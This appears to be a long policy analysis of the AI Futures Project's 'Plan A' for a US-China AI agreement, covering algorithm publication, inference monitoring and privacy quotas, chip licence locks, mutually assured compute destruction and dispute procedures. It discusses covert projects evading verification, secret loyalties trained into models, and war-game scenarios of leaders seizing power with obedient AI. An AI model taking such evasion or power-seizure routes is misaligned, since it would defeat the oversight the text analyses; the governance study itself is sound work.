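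The inventor of a new method might still gain a temporary advantage after publishing it. Suppose the method saves its inventor $10 million a day and rivals take 30 days to adopt it. Even if the inventor publishes at once, it will be $300 million ahead by the time they catch up. Researchers might also work harder on algorithms if they could win public credit for them. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project's discussion, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found the point about credit compelling and accepted that regulation would have to bring about the slowdown.

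Regulators may be unable to enforce a requirement to publish. Another reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper on a new training dataset, too vague for anyone to reproduce. Academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the problem with the paper, several companies have copied the technique. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, and would rather restrict chips, which are physical objects. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

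Companies could also shift their spending to research that only they can use, because it depends on their own data or hardware. The group would welcome some of this, since it wants progress that doesn't spread to covert projects. But such methods won't spread to honest competitors either, so the better regulators are at steering companies towards this work, the less publication will help anyone catch up. The plan needs both to keep progress from spreading to covert projects and to help competitors catch up, but it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

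Publication is also hard to undo. A new technique might improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and no ban could recall either the models or the technique. This gives governments a reason to start with redacted reports and publish more in stages, although the officials who control the redactions may never loosen them.

### Studies that companies would rather not do

Kokotajlo's group acknowledges another weakness. If a company had to immediately publish the results of any test of whether its model lies or sabotages work, it might stick to studies that made it look good. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see an embarrassing result.

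Outsiders could run many of the missing tests by buying time on the same machines, and competitors would have a strong motive to do so. Regulators could require other tests. Employees' knowledge of where their company's model is likely to go wrong would be harder to replace, because they might not write down a half-formed suspicion if they expected the world to read their notes.

### Publishing only part of the research

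Some proposals try to separate what the public needs from what a rival could use. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* would have governments publish methods for keeping AI under control, along with the code and tests, and keep secret the methods for making it more powerful. It argues that safety methods give no country an advantage over another, so sharing them makes everyone safer without weakening the country that shares them.

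The essay concedes that many methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, make a model both better behaved and more useful. Publishers could remove the sensitive details from such work, but other scientists might then be unable to reproduce it. An independent authority would decide what counted as safety research, which would give it a good deal of influence over what the public knew. The proposal would probably do less than full training records to expose a secret loyalty, because a published method doesn't show what a company did to a particular model.

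In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo had earlier proposed that companies share internal test results and safety cases, and give outside researchers monitored access. Publishing nearly all algorithms goes much further, and specialists are divided on it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of the plan but loves its push for more transparency and wider access. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written, and thinks its best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut the research down.

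The METR evaluator at Planned Obsolescence would prefer full publication but expects a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors. Full publication would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. The group agrees that it would sharply cut AI companies' profits, and expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it.

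### Keeping the ban and dropping the openness

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander worries most that a less idealistic government would pass the plan's ban on open weights but not its duty to publish algorithms. The plan does not tie the two together, so a government could keep the measure that concentrates power and drop the one that spreads it. People could then neither run their own advanced models nor learn how the remaining companies had trained theirs. Foreign models might not help, because the United States could order foreign companies to block American users, and Alexander expects them to comply.

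A reader in the AI Futures Project exchange generalized this, arguing that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version without the safeguards, and that the governments carrying out the plan will prefer that version. Kokotajlo answered that concentration is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some still democracies because transparency had helped prevent a power grab, would be far better than one dictator. He added that governments could turn authoritarian under every other plan too. Both replies are fair, but neither gives a government a reason to keep publishing.

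Legislators could put the two rules in the same law, so that the ban took effect only after publication had begun and lapsed if publication stopped. A halt in publication would at least be hard to hide, because everyone would notice if the public database stopped being updated. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to insist that the other pass such a law, since filtered transparency already gives both governments enough access to verify the deal without the other's citizens seeing anything. Public access would therefore depend on courts and legislatures in the United States and on the Communist Party in China.

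## What governments could read about their citizens

A government that could read inference records would know a great deal about anyone who used AI, because these records reveal what people ask, plan and write. They might include a patient's symptoms, a lawyer's draft or a candidate's campaign strategy. Records from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would also include the emails and files the agents work with. Training records, by contrast, mostly reveal a company's code, data and methods, so publishing them puts companies and regulators under public scrutiny.

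It could also search them with little computing power. Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, or about 10 trillion tokens at 600 tokens each. A small model with a billion parameters needs roughly 2 billion operations to read a token, or 2 × 10^22 operations for a day's output. About 240 H100s in 30 ordinary servers could do that in a day, running at half speed. The small model could then pass anything suspicious to a better one.

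How much a verifier needs to read depends on what the agreement forbids. To confirm that a data centre ran only approved models, the verifier has to know that the records are genuine, which hashes and proofs can show. If the agreement also bans certain uses, such as designing a virus, a person or a program has to examine the content. Cankaya wants one system to do both, and Plan A also needs both. Kokotajlo's group argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would find it very hard to get research help from the best legal AI, because inference monitors would notice.

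### Where someone could read the text

Encryption normally protects a request as it crosses the internet. The company has to decrypt the request before an ordinary AI service can answer it, and from then on several people or machines might read it. The table shows the path of the text through a data centre where taps copy the traffic after decryption.

| Where the text is | Who could read it if the verifier's computers re-execute the work | Who could read it if the prover's computers do |
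|---|---|---|
| Company's servers | The company, and the home government if it compels the company | The same |
| Network tap | Anyone who can get the raw traffic out of the device | The same |
| Archive of past traffic | The company and the home government | The same |
| Sealed checking facility | The verifier's computers, though they may send out only hashes | Only the prover's computers |
| Verifier's own offices | Nobody, unless the facility leaks | Nobody |

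Running the checks on the prover's computers removes the danger that a rival's machine will leak a private conversation, which could happen in seconds, but it doesn't change what the home government can read. The verifier receives only hashes because the records contain business secrets and customer data, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out. The prover, a government working with its own companies, keeps the readable text. The designs keep citizens' messages from foreigners but assume that the home side has them.

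The archive would create a new danger for some users, because a company that now deletes conversations would have to keep them until the verifier had chosen which ones to check. The states could shorten that period, for example by having the verifier choose its sample within an hour, after which the company could immediately delete everything else. If proofs were as fast as FlashProve's and 0.1 per cent of compute were set aside for them, the company would need to keep only about one request in 100,000 for longer. But the verifier would lose the chance to re-examine old traffic with better software, which is one of the attractions of Cankaya's design.

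### Risk tiers and privacy quotas

Plan A sorts inference into three tiers:

- **Extreme risk** covers AI that does AI research. It runs only inside the guarded research sites, under specially designed controls.
- **High risk** covers AI that helps to build robots, chips or chip-making equipment, or that does research in dangerous fields such as engineered pandemics. It runs at ordinary inference sites, but operators must log its work.
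- **Lower risk** covers everything else, including chatbots and most work in medicine, law and architecture. Operators may offer zero data retention here, which means that they keep no record of requests and answers.

Even with zero data retention, models would refuse some requests and automatic filters would look for misuse. Only models behind the frontier could run with full protection. Guards would carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the unprotected lower-risk ones, to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Those logs would have to stay out of the sites' transparent database, because anyone may request its contents.

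Somebody also has to decide which tier a conversation belongs to. One participant in the AI Futures Project debate guessed that a classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, would check for hazardous subjects and that operators would not keep any conversation it cleared. A government could use such a program against its critics by adding protest to the list of subjects.

In July 2026, the critic 1a3orn reported the plan's worldwide limits on each kind of protection. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, did not dispute them.

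| Protection | Limit in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001%, or about one part in a million |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9% |

Probabilistic protection presumably means operators keep a random sample of conversations and delete the rest. If they kept one in a thousand, a person who had ten conversations a day would have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3650) of having at least one kept within a year.

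Full protection would cover only one in a million chips once the world had enough to reach all three limits, which is a long way off. At the start of 2029, the scenario leaves about 100 million H100-equivalents for inference. If the same limits applied then, full protection could cover one in a thousand of those chips and probabilistic protection all the others. Unless governments raised the first two limits, the private share would shrink as the number of chips grew.

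A hundred thousand H100-equivalents is about a fifteenth of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre by compute. At the rate of Cankaya's fleet, and if the chips are comparable, it could answer 8.5 billion short requests a day, about one for every person alive. But it could run only about 5 million AI agents that each used a million tokens a day. So the quota might cover a simple private question to an older model, but not the AI that most people depended on at work.

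One reason to limit private computing is that a verifier has nothing to re-execute if an operator keeps no records, so the operator's chips might be doing something other than what it claims. If a state networked 100,000 H100-equivalents and trained a model on them at half speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in 12 days. Limiting network speed and regularly wiping memory would make such training much harder without anyone reading a message, so governments that adopted these measures could allow a larger private quota. A covert project could still ask a private model its research questions, and a larger quota would let it get more of this help.

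AI companies already face a version of this problem. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced that customers with zero-data-retention arrangements would keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had previewed a technique that it says will let it serve its most advanced models to businesses safely without retaining their data.

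Governments could leave conversation records with the customer. The verifier would hold a hash of each conversation and ask the customer for the text only if that conversation was sampled. Large firms could manage this, but individuals would often lose files, and the verifier couldn't tell a lost file from a hidden one.

### The argument over surveillance

1a3orn thinks Plan A would give governments the means to read almost everything, with only a promise to protect privacy. Nearly all AI work would move into data centres with taps, and companies could no longer release new advanced open-weight models for people to run privately. 1a3orn expects that people will by then use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, and compares the situation to a government having physical access to every file on your computer. The plan has elaborate measures to stop either state from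 leaving the deal, but 1a3orn finds none that would make them honour zero data retention, and calls this "a hope, which is not a plan". Séb Krier likewise objects that the verification system is designed to detect a state that breaks the agreement, and would do little to prevent a state from abusing the system.

Alexander's defence on Astral Codex Ten is mostly that the chip rules apply to factories, corporate buyers and data centres. That is a good answer to people who fear that inspectors will search their laptops, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's concern about what happens to the text people send to those data centres.

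He also argues that AI companies already monitor chats, and this does bear on 1a3orn's complaint. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent threat. Alexander presents Plan A as an improvement because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. But under the limits that 1a3orn reports, zero data retention would cover little compute and only older models.

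The Canadian case also shows that a company can control whether the police learn what its users write. OpenAI may have made the wrong decision, but a government with its own access to the traffic would not have needed to wait for the company to decide.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's group, says that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or use export controls to stop it from deploying a model. The group argues that taps would spread power, because foreign governments and the public would see what the US government can already see. This argument is persuasive for training records, but it can't apply to private conversations, because showing those to foreign governments and the public would only make the intrusion worse.

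A commenter in the AI Futures Project debate explained why direct access would be an escalation. American officials can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if they have good reason to suspect evidence of wrongdoing in them. They might lie about the reason, but they have to lie to someone outside the government. With their own connection to the hardware, they would not need to convince anyone. A reader of the response to Krier added that using existing powers uses up a lot of the government's political capital, and that it may lose in court. These replies directly address the group's argument and seem right, because although the government already has access, someone else usually has the chance to refuse or object.

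Kokotajlo replies to 1a3orn mainly by comparing Plan A with the alternatives. He says surveillance would be worse under what his group calls Plans B, C and D, the last of which is close to an unrestrained race, and that only Plan S, a shutdown of large-scale AI research, could plausibly be less frightening. His reasons are that Plan A would spread frontier AI more widely and open its training to the public. But public training records do little to expose a government that reads private messages, because reading them leaves no trace in those records. Even if the alternatives are worse, Plan A may still have no way to enforce its privacy rules, as 1a3orn argues.

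He also says that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. This answers the complaint about quotas and suggests the group could raise them, but he doesn't explain who would make governments respect the larger quota. Another critic asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could ask for the same deal without zero data retention.

One participant in the debate expected competition to help protect privacy. If published research left many companies with similar models, they would need another way to compete, and privacy is a natural choice. European governments might also want to use a European company's AI for state secrets. They would then audit it jointly so that none could spy on the others, and private customers could use the same service. 1a3orn doubted that governments would open such a service to foreigners, or that the European Union,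 China or the United States cared enough about privacy to compete over it. To 1a3orn, start-ups that run open-weight models on their own servers seemed more promising.

People who never used those services might still benefit from them. 1a3orn compares this with strong encryption. If enough people use encryption, a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion can switch to it. 1a3orn put the chance of open-weight models remaining available throughout a period of very rapid AI progress at "pretty low", with or without Plan A. So the plan may not be unusually bad for privacy, but it would give up one of the few protections that don't depend on a government's good behaviour.

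### Protection from one's own government

Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs and checks on the prover's own computers all protect one state from another. None of them limits what the home state can read, because it supplies the records. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says that monitoring gives states some of the knowledge they lack but does not address the principal-agent problem. Here, that problem is how to make a government act in its citizens' interests.

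The rival state is better placed to help, because it would have inspectors on site and could threaten to leave the deal. The two governments could write zero data retention into the treaty. They would approve only programs that deleted conversations, and spot-check each other's data centres to see whether they ran those programs.

The taps would also help, because a ministry that wanted a copy of everything would have to get it out of the building. Cankaya's fleet sends about 20 terabytes of replies a day, or 236 megabytes a second. Sending a second copy would double that traffic, and inspectors would almost certainly notice.

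Inspectors might not notice a more selective operation. Copying a hundred replies a day from each of 10,000 dissidents would take 1.2 gigabytes a day, or 14 kilobytes a second, which is hard to spot in the traffic of a large data centre. A government that had the decryption keys could also copy messages from a cable outside the site, where the inspectors have no cameras. Deletion is also hard to prove. A memory wipe can show that a machine no longer holds a conversation, but not that nobody copied it first.

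It is also unclear why either state would protect the other's citizens. The United States and China might each be glad to expose the other, but if both wanted to read their own citizens' messages, they could quietly agree to ignore each other's surveillance. Inspectors from several other countries would have less reason to go along with such an agreement, but they would need access to the programs that handle private messages, which would give more foreign officials a chance to spy.

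Courts can restrain a government that obeys them. American judges could require a warrant for each person's conversations and hear challenges from companies that refused an order. Kokotajlo's group suggests using courts as a "backstop" when a regulator does a bad job, which Krier mocks as reinventing judicial review. Courts are less useful against secret surveillance, because people can't sue over something they don't know about. Exposing it would depend on data-centre staff, who would need legal protection for reporting it. China's courts are unlikely to stop surveillance that the leadership wants, because the Communist Party controls them.

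Engineers could also make it harder for the operator to read messages. A user's device might encrypt a request so that only a sealed-off part of a processor could decrypt it. A government would then have to break into the processor or compel its maker to help. The American government could pressure Nvidia, and the Chinese government could pressure a Chinese chipmaker, so this protection would make surveillance harder and involve more people who might refuse, without ruling it out. *Additional research for Plan A* lists privacy-preserving auditing as work still to do. Someone from Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, commented on the list that it was keen to work on this.

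People can avoid the data centre by running a model on their own machines. Under Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, the models they could run would fall further behind those in data centres each year. Governments could exempt models that testing shows are too weak for dangerous uses, and raise the permitted capability level as defences improve. Kokotajlo has said that the plan would still work without the ban, so this exemption should weaken the agreement only slightly, and it would protect people even if their government broke its promise.

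## Who can switch AI off, and who decides

A government that detects a breach of an AI agreement needs some way to respond. If it can disable the other side's chips, it goes beyond verification and controls whether its rival's AI can run. Any office that can withdraw licences for chips, programs or data centres has the same power.

### Locks, licences and keys

A hardware lock stops a chip unless the chip keeps receiving permission to run. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo explains how Plan A would use such locks. New American chips would work only while they received a code from China, and new Chinese chips only while they received one from the United States. Engineers could build this with digital signatures:

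1. The key-holder keeps a private key, and the manufacturer stores a matching public key in the chip. With the public key, the chip can check a signature but can't forge one.
2. The key-holder signs a licence that names the chip and covers, say, the next 24 hours.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires. A counter that the owner can't turn back prevents the reuse of old licences.
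4. To stop the chip, the key-holder sends no new licence.

Short licences let the key-holder stop a project quickly, but they also make accidents worse. With a one-day licence, a lost key or a long network failure could shut down AI services across a country by the next morning.

Each key-holder's power depends on how many key-holders there are and how many licences a chip needs. If n bodies hold keys and a chip needs licences from at least m of them, any n − m + 1 can stop it by refusing. With five key-holders, stopping a chip takes three refusals if it needs three licences, but only one if it needs all five. Plan A gives the rival state sole power to stop the chips. That makes the threat credible, because no ally of a cheating state can block it, but it also means nobody can overrule the rival if it acts out of malice or by mistake.

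A home government might want keys to its own companies' chips as well. It could then stop an executive from training secret loyalties into a model, but it could also cut off a company that served its political opponents. Requiring a judge's signature before officials withhold a domestic licence would reduce that danger.

Locks could also make an agreement less intrusive. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, then replace some of their visits with tamper-resistant controls once such controls exist. But a government that secretly removed the locks from its own chips would escape the threat, so Plan A also includes a cruder method.

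### The threat to destroy compute

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each build their new data centres where the other could easily reach them, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal collapsed, each state could seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before they could be seized, so neither state would have them. He prefers this to missile strikes on data centres near Washington, which could start a world war. His group calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

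The threat is meant to make the chip build-up during the deal reversible. Arms agreements do lapse. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the AI deal lapsed, companies would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

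Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how much faster that race would be. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up would therefore be

5^2 = 25 times in 2033, and 5^4 = 625 times in 2040.

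An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. In the 2040 case, a chip with a one-day licence might still be running when the explosion ended.

Chip factories and robots could soon replace any data centres a rival destroyed, so Plan A puts the factories and robots in special zones that the rival could destroy too. Forethought estimates that carrying out the threat would then destroy most of the physical economy.

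The two states would not suffer equally. Each would keep some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Forethought calculates that destroying the rest in 2040 would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. The critic 1a3orn, in the AI Futures Project debate, fears that China might instead gain an advantage because its economy depends less on AI chips. Whichever is right, the state that expected to lose less could use the threat of destruction in disputes unrelated to AI safety. 1a3orn adds that a government might refuse to sign because an unstable leader on the other side could carry out the threat on a whim.

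The countries that host the data centres would also gain power, since they could destroy them. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of as sovereign states. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries could take their place, and that a host might demand a share of the data centres or the right to see inside them. That would let a third party expose both superpowers. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy the data centres, and would not want North Korea to have it.

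A third AI power would complicate the threat further. Suppose Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. Neither country could then disable all of Europe's compute on its own. The United States would have to rely on China to disable the rest, and Forethought warns that China and Europe could stage an intelligence explosion together. So the wider spread of AI that Plan A proposes as a protection against monopoly makes its main sanction harder to use.

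### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a signal that both sides can recognise. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other would see a launch. 1a3orn asks how well deterrence would work if a panel of quarrelsome experts had to decide whether anyone had launched anything. A dangerous advance in AI might be that hard to recognise, because two competent scientists could read the same training records and disagree about what the model would do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) raises the same difficulty about wider proposals to deter states from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects.

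The incentives also differ from those in a nuclear stand-off, where the fear of retaliation stops a state from striking first. Under Plan A, the first strike is the punishment for cheating, so that fear discourages the state that is supposed to punish. Rodriguez put this argument to Kokotajlo in the interview and credited it to Tom Davidson.

A simple calculation shows how expert disagreement and the cost of retaliation combine. Suppose a state would lose D if the other side's project ended in disaster, and C if both sides lost their data centres. If p is the chance of disaster and destruction would certainly prevent it, the state should act only when

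pD > C, or p > C/D.

With D at 100 and C at 10, a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify action. If the economy comes to depend on AI and C rises to 40, the risk has to exceed 40 per cent. Of three advisers who put the risk at 5, 20 and 60 per cent, two would favour action in the first case and only one in the second. A cheat could exploit this by choosing projects that most experts considered only moderately dangerous.

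Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants destruction to be so expensive that governments would use it only to prevent something worse, not over a tariff. He also described to 80,000 Hours how the threat could fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours faster AI, companies present a plausible case that they can build superintelligence safely, and other governments are worried but not enough to wreck their economies. The United States bets that they won't carry out the threat and goes ahead. He thinks even this would be better than today's race, because several years of slower and more public research would have come first.

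The threat could also fail if it were carried out too late. A state that cheats might copy its model weights to a safe location, disable the locks or send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each state's armed forces from the area around the data centres it owns abroad. It also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, because a government that deliberated for a few days might miss its chance.

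Automation would make the threat more credible, but someone would still have to decide in advance what counted as a violation. It would also mean that a technical fault could cause a catastrophe. If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 1 − 0.9999^3650, or about 31 per cent. Friedman fears that even with humans in charge, a false alarm could prompt a state to strike before it lost the ability to do so. Nuclear powers reduce that pressure by hiding some weapons in submarines, which can survive a first strike, whereas Plan A deliberately makes the data centres vulnerable.

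The states could avoid some of these problems by having fewer data centres to destroy. Davidson would begin by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, other states would have time to react while companies built more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main objection is that nobody can undo the invention of an algorithm, and extra compute could also be used for safer but less efficient kinds of AI. Forethought answers that governments could start with a chip ban and relax it later, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. That is a strong reason to start with the ban, provided covert projects can't easily steal the better software.

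### Settling disputes before anyone uses the switch

1a3orn's main objection to Plan A is that it explains in detail what the two states could see and destroy, but hardly explains how they would decide what to allow.

In the scenario's example, the United States and China quarrel in 2031 over continual learning, which lets an AI pick up new skills after its release. A Chinese company gets promising results. The method could be very profitable, but safety tests rely on examining a model before release, and one that kept learning might become dangerous later. Chinese regulators think the work is fine. American regulators and independent assessors want a ban. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, the two men threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe,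 "weighted by bargaining clout".

1a3orn replies that an agreement is supposed to limit that kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure that should sometimes produce a different result from a contest of strength. Without such a procedure, governments would be agreeing to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". There is also little reason to expect the stronger side to be right about safety. 1a3orn suspects the procedure is missing because two members have no way to break a tie and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

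Kokotajlo answered that his group had debated how much structure to impose, and he thinks it made the right choice. He would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. Until then, he thinks openness and the threat of destruction would be better than the current situation, even if governments had to improvise in each case. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States could respond to a moderately worrying project with tariffs or a snub over the Olympics, and that the more frightening a project was, the less likely it would be to go ahead.

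That is a fair description of diplomacy, but it doesn't answer 1a3orn's point that governments would want to know the rules before giving a rival power over their economies. The MIRI draft at least commits its members to a dispute process, to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions". A treaty between the United States and China could be more specific. If one state objected to a method, both might have to suspend it for 60 days while scientists appointed by each side published their reasons. If they still disagreed, the objecting state could use only the penalties listed in the treaty, starting with refusing to license 1 per cent of the other's chips for a week.

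This procedure would need no casting vote. Hardware locks would suit it better than data centres in Mongolia, because a key-holder can withhold a few licences but can't seize 1 per cent of a country's AI industry. A state could still abuse the procedure by raising repeated objections to delay a competitor, so the treaty would have to limit how many each state could make. No rule for settling disputes helps when both governments are wrong, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

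### The neighbouring plan

The two governments might also agree to shut others out of power. A commenter in the AI Futures Project debate raised this danger, objecting that for every plan there is a similar one without its safeguards. The commenter reasons that the governments and companies in charge hold the power that matters and can bargain with one another, so they have no need to leave any of it to outsiders.

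In a war game run by Kokotajlo's group, researchers solved the technical problem of making AI obey, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Europe, other powers and many Americans tried to stop them, apparently with little success. A role-playing exercise is weak evidence about what real leaders would do, but it shows that rivalry between two states may not protect anyone else.

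The objection becomes clearer with some notation. Let g be what the governments would gain by dropping a protection, c what outsiders could make them lose in return, and q the chance that outsiders find out and act in time. The governments keep the protection if

qc > g.

If g is 10 and c is 50, the protection survives when q is above 0.2. Publishing more information raises q. But c falls if AI replaces workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse orders. Once c is below 10, the governments will drop the protection even if everyone is certain to find out, so transparency works only while the people watching still have some power of their own.

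Two rival states might agree to overlook each other's abuses of any kind, not only surveillance. Their leaders can make such a bargain in one telephone call. Six governments would find it harder, especially if some had to face voters who objected.

Legislatures would need their own access to the evidence and a power the president could not take away. Kokotajlo suggests giving the US government the power to regulate AI, with a congressional committee or the Supreme Court overseeing the president's decisions. Congress could also grant the new powers for only a year at a time, so that they would expire unless it renewed them. But these checks would work only if officials and soldiers, and any AI that had replaced them, obeyed Congress when the president defied it. Courts depend on the same obedience, and on someone knowing enough to sue.

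Other countries would need to control something that the two leading powers could not quickly replace. The Netherlands has this leverage today through ASML's machines, and countries that host data centres would have some under Plan A. They would have to turn it into a veto or a key before signing, because the two powers could later build their own machines or move the data centres. Plan A as Alexander describes it offers other countries much less. They would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who received AI services and a share of the wealth, and he calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. 1a3orn doubts that China would ever let a group of democracies outvote it.

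The commenter concedes that a plan might make it structurally impossible for its members to collude, and that an alert public could insist on protections, but is very pessimistic about both. That pessimism is reasonable if two leaders have sole control, but less convincing if an abuse would need the help of several governments, a legislature and thousands of officials, because not all of those people would gain from it.

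### Four ways to arrange control

Plan A relies on two states inspecting each other directly, with no global regulator. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency and, as a further step, a single project run by the United States and its allies. MIRI proposes halting frontier development.

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can stop work | Who can catch up with the leader |
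|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutual inspection | Both governments; the public, if research is open | Each state, by disabling the other's chips; national regulators at home | Perhaps ten companies in several countries |
| International agency | The agency and national regulators | National regulators; states that export chips | Certified countries that can afford the chips |
| Single joint project | Member governments and companies | Whoever controls the project | Nobody, once it has absorbed the others |
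| Halt | Both governments and the coalition's inspectors | The United States and China, through their council | Nobody legally; a secret project could pull ahead |

Belfield's agency would check that each country regulated its own developers properly. National regulators might have to approve large training runs in advance and decide whether companies could release the results. Under a second agreement, only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is practical because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

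Refusing to sell chips is a much gentler sanction than switching them off. Suppose a country has 10 per cent of the world's chips when exporters stop selling to it, and the world total doubles every year. Its share falls to 5 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after two. No services stop overnight, and a mistaken decision is easy to reverse. But the sanction is too slow to stop a violation already under way, and it does little to a country that makes its own chips, such as China. In practice the exporting countries, led by the United States, would hold more power than the agency.

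Belfield acknowledges that these plans would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending mainly on compute. This problem is more serious now than in 2024, because Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An agency might therefore monitor every large data centre while each army kept its robots from being inspected, including any that its head of state had made personally loyal.

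The joint project would start as a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks it could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. It might not displace many competitors, because by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, which few could afford. Oversight by several governments is better than oversight by one, but of the four arrangements, this one depends most on its leaders staying honest. If a faction captured the project, or someone planted a secret loyalty in its models, no independent AI of similar strength would exist to detect the problem or resist the faction.

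### Whether only a halt avoids concentrated power

The commenter who raised the neighbouring-plan objection concludes that nothing short of a halt can prevent concentrated power. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that a halt might be the only option better than Plan A in this respect, and said in another AI Futures Project discussion that it might be the better plan overall. The reasoning is that nobody can capture an AI capable of replacing an army or a civil service if nobody builds one.

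People would still have to enforce a halt. Under MIRI's draft, governments would register chips, restrict research and track the people able to do it. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and then sanctions, and members could go on to disrupt those countries' projects by other means. Scher and colleagues keep the governing council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several states and openness as safeguards. But the United States and China would control the council, and they could drop these safeguards as easily as they could drop the privacy rules in Plan A.

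Those enforcing a halt could stop everyone else's AI development and continue their own in secret. In about four of roughly 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project, an international agreement had shut down most data centres while the United States, China or both ran a covert project on a small stock of smuggled chips. Such a project would gain on everyone else for as long as they kept to the halt.

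The claim is therefore too strong. A halt would leave governments with the power to forbid AI, which is dangerous, but much less dangerous than sole control of a superhuman workforce. It would remain the less dangerous option only if the secret projects stayed small. Dismantling existing chips and factories would help, because anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve today's AI services, and they accept that a state that openly broke the agreement might therefore move quickly.

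Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting a halt, including years of proven success in making AI safe and the creation of a globally monitored development project. Governments would then have to decide who ran that project, who could inspect it and who could shut it down. The United States and China would make those decisions unless other countries had gained a vote by then.

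## Why Washington and Beijing might accept or refuse such access

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither had agreed to let the other inspect anything. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Most of what they put in writing about AI dates from the September meeting.

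### Written and spoken agreements

AI is the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two sides would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same text but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

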